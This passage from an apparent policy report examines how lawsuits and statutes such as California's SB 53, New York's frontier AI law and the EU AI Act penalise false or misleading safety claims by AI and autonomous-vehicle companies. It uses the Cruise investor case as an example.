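Investors can sue too. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. Investors sued that December, and in March 2025 a federal court let key claims proceed. Pao and colleagues explain that the court compared Cruise's public statements with what regulators had on record and found a big enough gap to justify this. The ruling wasn't a final judgment that Cruise had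 committed fraud.

The court let investors sue over Cruise's claim that its cars had "Level 4" autonomy, because an engineering standard defines that term and the court could test the claim against it. It didn't let them sue over the description "fully driverless", because reasonable people would take that to mean only that nobody sat behind the wheel.

Legal risk gives companies a reason to write vague progress reports. Pao and colleagues, partners at a law firm, advise companies to watch for words like "all" and "every", and consider plain, non-technical language safer than terms with a standard definition. Courts often treat general statements about safety as puffery, promotion that no reasonable investor relies on. So "We take election integrity seriously" is legally safer than "We removed 412 of 1,900 flagged accounts", although only the second helps a reader. An accord that required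 precise entries from every company would at least stop any of them from gaining an advantage by being vaguer than its competitors.

Pao and colleagues also recommend recording the factual basis for each claim before publishing it. A company that does this already has most of what it needs for the evidence field.

California's SB 53 deals more directly with AI safety claims. Large frontier developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about whether they comply with their own safety frameworks. According to the National Law Review, only the state attorney general can seek the penalty, because the law doesn't allow private lawsuits over non-compliance. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million during drafting. They also exempted statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under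 the circumstances.

If a company puts the White House accord's controls into its safety framework and then lies about following them, the state could act under SB 53, though the law does not enforce the accord itself. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer earning $500 million, around the level at which the stricter duties begin. The law's protection for whistleblowers may matter more, because employees are often the only people who know that a statement is false. The National Law Review notes that companies can't retaliate against employees who report violations, and that large developers must keep an anonymous channel for such reports.

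The duties under SB 53 are already in force, but California is still deciding how to implement them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) expects those decisions to affect AI governance elsewhere. The law may also change. In August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the White House accord's first deadlines. It bans materially false or misleading statements in developers' reports to the state and requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

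The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but it is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act, which is binding. A signatory that breaks the code doesn't automatically owe a fine, because the European Commission has to establish a breach of the Act itself. The Act also lets the Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models for answering its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission's power to impose such fines was due to begin on 2 August 2026. The rule on misleading information applies to what a company tells the Commission, so it probably doesn't cover a false claim that appears only in a public progress report.
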